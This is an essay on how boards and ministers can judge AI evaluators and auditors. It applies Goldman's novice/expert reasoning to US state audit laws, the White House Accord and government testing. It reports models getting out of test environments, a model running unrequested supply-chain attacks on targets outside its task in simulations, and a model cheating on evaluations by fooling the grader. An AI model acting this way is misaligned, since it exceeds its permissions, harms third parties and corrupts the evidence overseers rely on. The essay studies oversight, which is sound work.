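Company directors, ministers and legislators can ask for evidence that an AI system is safe, but few could produce or check it themselves. This is especially true of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, developed by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Decision-makers depend on evaluators, who test what a model can do, and on auditors, who check whether a company follows the law or its own rules. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws about AI auditors, and six American companies promised at the White House to work with them.

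### Choosing between experts without being one

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that laypeople who rely on experts do so blindly. Goldman thought novices could often do better by judging the experts instead of the question itself, and he discussed five kinds of evidence they could use.

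| Kind of evidence | What a board or minister can obtain about an AI evaluator |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | A debate between the evaluator and a critic |
| Agreement from other experts | A second evaluation of the same model |
| Appraisals of the experts, including credentials | References and qualifications, and in a few years California's designations and register |
| Interests and biases | Contracts, sources of funding and former employers |
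| Track record | Earlier statements about models, compared with what happened later |

Directors who watch two experts debate can't assess the technical claims, but they can notice if one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that a polished debater can look better informed than she is. A board could easily arrange such a debate by inviting the evaluator and someone who thinks the tests were inadequate to the same meeting.

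A second opinion is worth much less if the second expert has only read the first one's report. Suppose an evaluator clears 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, and a board thinks a new model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. If the evaluator clears the model, the chance that it is safe rises from 50% to 75%. When another evaluator clears it too, the odds that it is safe grow by the factor

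P(second clears it | first clears it, model safe) / P(second clears it | first clears it, model dangerous)

If the second evaluator is equally good, runs her own tests and makes mistakes unrelated to her colleague's, the factor is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3, and the chance rises to 90%. If she repeats her colleague's verdict, both probabilities are 1 and the chance stays at 75%, however many others do the same. Goldman shows that the chance also stays at 75% if she agrees only some of the time, as long as she is equally likely to agree whether her colleague is right or wrong. For much the same reason, the Ombudsman who relied on the departments' own account of Robodebt added little to it.

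A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily than their competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' money swayed anyone, because companies may sponsor research mainly on drugs that already look promising. But a director who knows only that a drug company paid for a favourable report still has good reason to read it more sceptically.

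Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether she was right. Evaluators could build a similar record by publishing dated forecasts, for example that a model will not get out of its test environment. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models got out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A minister needs no technical training to compare such an incident with the evaluator's earlier forecast.

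*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, questions whether this approach can reliably move people from doubt to a better-justified judgement. It does take some expertise to know whether two evaluators really worked independently, or whether a forecast was hard to get right. Goldman himself called his conclusion mixed. But a board has an advantage over a novice such as a juror, who has to rely on the witnesses who are called, because it can demand evidence as a condition of doing business.

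### Who hires the auditor, and who reads the report

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, on organisations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Some developers have also pledged to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company.

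| Scheme | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who reads the result | What follows from a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | The developer, then the state and the public, with redactions | Possible fines |
| California SB 813 | The client, if it wants an assessment | Left to the contract | The client | No penalty, but a court may consider the audit |
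| California AB 1405 | The client | Left to the contract, but the auditor must report gaps | The client | No penalty for the client under this law |
| White House Accord | The developer | Not specified | A committee of the developer's board | The committee should ensure that the company fixes the problem |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer decides whom to admit | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whoever the developer agrees to | No legal consequence |

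Illinois, California and New York have frontier AI safety laws, but only Illinois requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the auditor's pay depend on the findings.

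The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly means publishing a safety framework and following it. The framework has to cover catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and so contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. But the developer sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model is too capable, so a company with lax thresholds could keep to them and pass its audit.

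Auditors can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes, though the company may require them to read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditors' report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The company must explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows, but officials who suspect the company cut the most damaging passage would have to press it for more information.

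The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Illinois law and up to $3 million for later violations, Davis Wright Tremaine reports. For a company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, and bad publicity may cost it more. A critical report does not by itself stop a company from releasing a model.

California's SB 813 directs a state agency to work out, by January 2028, how organisations can be officially designated as competent and independent assessors of AI risk. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states explicitly that the law doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit, and the office of the bill's author, Senator McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The designation would give boards a credential of the kind Goldman describes, from a body that has examined the assessor's methods and conflicts of interest.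 Each designated organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at particular companies.

Registration under AB 1405 will be a weaker credential. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits that check compliance with California law, but the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires them only to submit information about their standards and qualifications, with no test of competence. The reporting requirement is more useful, because auditors must list what they did not assess and what they were unable to see. Lawmakers also weakened a rule on changing jobs. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such work during the audit.

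The White House Accord is shorter and has no legal force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to put controls on their models, have an internal team check them, and work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A committee of independent directors is to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing.

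Under the accord, the findings go to directors, who can order a company's managers to delay a release. But directors will depend on management for the auditor's independence unless the committee chooses the auditor, sets the scope and meets the auditor without managers present. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (October 2026). The four commitments do not give Clayton the right to read the auditors' reports.

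The pledges on embedded evaluators date from 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic pledged to admit them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. An evaluator inside a company could notice problems during training that an annual auditor would miss. But she may also come to see the staff as colleagues, and a company that can withdraw her access has some influence over what she writes. It would help if she could take her concerns to the board or a regulator without needing permission.

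### Governments that test models themselves

The UK's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers to test frontier models, sometimes before release. In September 2026, it reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out such attacks in 6.3% of runs. These figures come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

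The institute ran these tests with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off, so they are evidence of what could happen if the filters failed, but they do not show how often the public version would behave this way. The developer doesn't pay the institute, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But the institute is not a regulator. It relies on companies for early access and can't keep a model off the market. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, more than three weeks before the findings became public, although the institute may have told OpenAI and ministers sooner.

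The American government has also sought earlier access. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 on federal review of frontier models before their release, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that a draft proposed 90 days for the review, but the final order allows 30, after the industry objected. A shorter review leaves less time to repeat a test or settle a dispute over scoring, which can change a result completely.

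### Three time horizons for one model

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, is known for measuring their "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. It did not consider any of the three figures robust.

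A simplified example shows how much scoring can matter. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person 50 hours. It solves 6 honestly, fails 6 and cheats on 8, for instance by fooling the program that marks its work.

| How evaluators count cheating | Successes | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 6 of 20 | 30% | Below 50 hours |
| Not at all | 6 of 12 | 50% | 50 hours |
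| As success | 14 of 20 | 70% | Above 50 hours |

The highest of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the lowest, a range from a day and a half of work to nearly seven 40-hour weeks. METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three figures are far above that.

A director who saw only one of these numbers would be badly misled, but all three together show that the model cheated often enough to change the result. That matters to anyone who plans to leave it working alone. Which figure to start from depends on the decision. A company that wants to hand over programming work should start from the lowest, because it has no use for a solution that only fools the checker. A minister worried about cyberattacks should focus more on the cheating itself, since getting round the rules of a test may take some of the same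 skills as breaking into a computer.

The test itself can also be faulty. AI companies have often quoted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, to show how well their models write code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

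The 138 problems are 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems are faulty. Faulty tests lower the score of a model that writes good code, and earlier exposure raises the score of one that remembers the answers, so two models with the same score could differ a great deal in ability. OpenAI competes on such scores, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the research organisation Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. By Goldman's reasoning, Epoch's rating adds to the evidence only to the extent that Epoch examined the problems itself.

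A non-specialist who receives an evaluation could ask:

- What did the model have to do in the test, and how does that relate to the decision we have to make?
- Which version did you test, and which safeguards were switched on?
- How did you count doubtful cases, and what would the result be if you counted them differently?
- Is the result within the range that your test can measure reliably?
- Has anyone checked the answer key, and could the model have seen the problems before?
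- What did you ask to see or test but could not?
- Who paid you, and who could change or delay your report?
- What result would have led you to advise against using the model, and did you write that down beforehand?

A person can ask these questions without understanding how a language model works. Some answers will still be too technical for them to judge, but a second evaluator can say whether those answers make sense.

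### Objections to relying on auditors

In all five schemes, the company being examined chooses its examiner. The Illinois law stops a developer from paying more for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year without having to explain the change. Defenders can reply that the lead auditor has to sign the report and that publishing it puts the auditor's reputation at stake. But this protects against lenient audits only if outsiders can later find out that the auditor was wrong, and redactions make that harder. A state could make auditors less dependent on developers by assigning them from a list and collecting the fee itself. California's designated organisations could eventually provide such a list.

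Illinois could build the track records that Goldman's novice needs. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, so officials could compare each incident with the company's latest audit. The law doesn't require officials to make that comparison, and the state's public reports will contain only anonymised and combined incident information. Boards choosing an auditor would learn more if the state also published how often each auditor had missed problems that later came to light.

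Good auditors may also be hard to find. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that people in AI safety have roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise before the Illinois requirement begins. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that make them, and rules that keep former employees off an audit reduce the supply further. California bars people from auditing anything they worked on for the client in the previous 12 months.

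The shortage is less serious for checking whether a company followed its own procedures, because accountants and other experienced auditors can partly do this work. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants work largely under their existing professional standards. Testing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid takes much rarer skills. If auditors are scarce, there may be plenty of reports on whether companies followed their procedures and few on what their models can do. Governments that employ their own testers can do some of this testing, but they compete with the companies for the same people.

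Even a competent and honest audit can reassure people too much. Ben Green's objection to human oversight, that it can make a flawed system look safe enough to use, also applies to auditors. When a headline reports that a company "passed its safety audit", the company may only have kept its own promises. The California laws guard against this a little. The state has to announce that registration is not an endorsement, and under SB 813 an audit does not settle a lawsuit over harm.

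For most models, the alternative to a limited audit is the developer's own account, not a thorough public test, so the objection is not decisive. A limited audit still gives critics a signed document to question, and its most valuable part may be a clear statement of what the auditor could not examine. There are no results yet to show whether audits prevent harm, because the first ones under the Illinois law are still more than a year away.

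### What decision-makers have to do themselves

Evaluators can estimate how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack, but ministers have to make the political decision about how much of that risk the public should bear in return for the benefits. Boards have to make the same decision about their own companies' risks. If neither does, the developer's staff will decide for them when they set the thresholds in a safety framework. Directors and ministers should therefore decide what level of risk they would refuse, and do so before they see the results, because someone who has already announced a launch date is much more likely to judge a disappointing result acceptable.

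Decision-makers also have to ask for evidence against what they hope to do. The ministers responsible for Robodebt received warnings and ignored them, and a better auditor would not have changed that. A board could ask each evaluator for the strongest reason not to release a model, and pay someone to look for faults in the evaluation. The minutes should record how the board answered the objections, so an outsider can later see whether it took them seriously.

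Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the system. Sterz and colleagues include the power to intervene among their four conditions for effective oversight, and none of the five schemes gives it to the auditor. A board can delay its own company's model, but a hospital or ministry that buys one needs a contract that lets it suspend use without penalty. It also needs another way to do the work. A benefits agency, for example, should keep enough experienced caseworkers to process claims by hand, and have them do so for a few days each year to make sure they still can.
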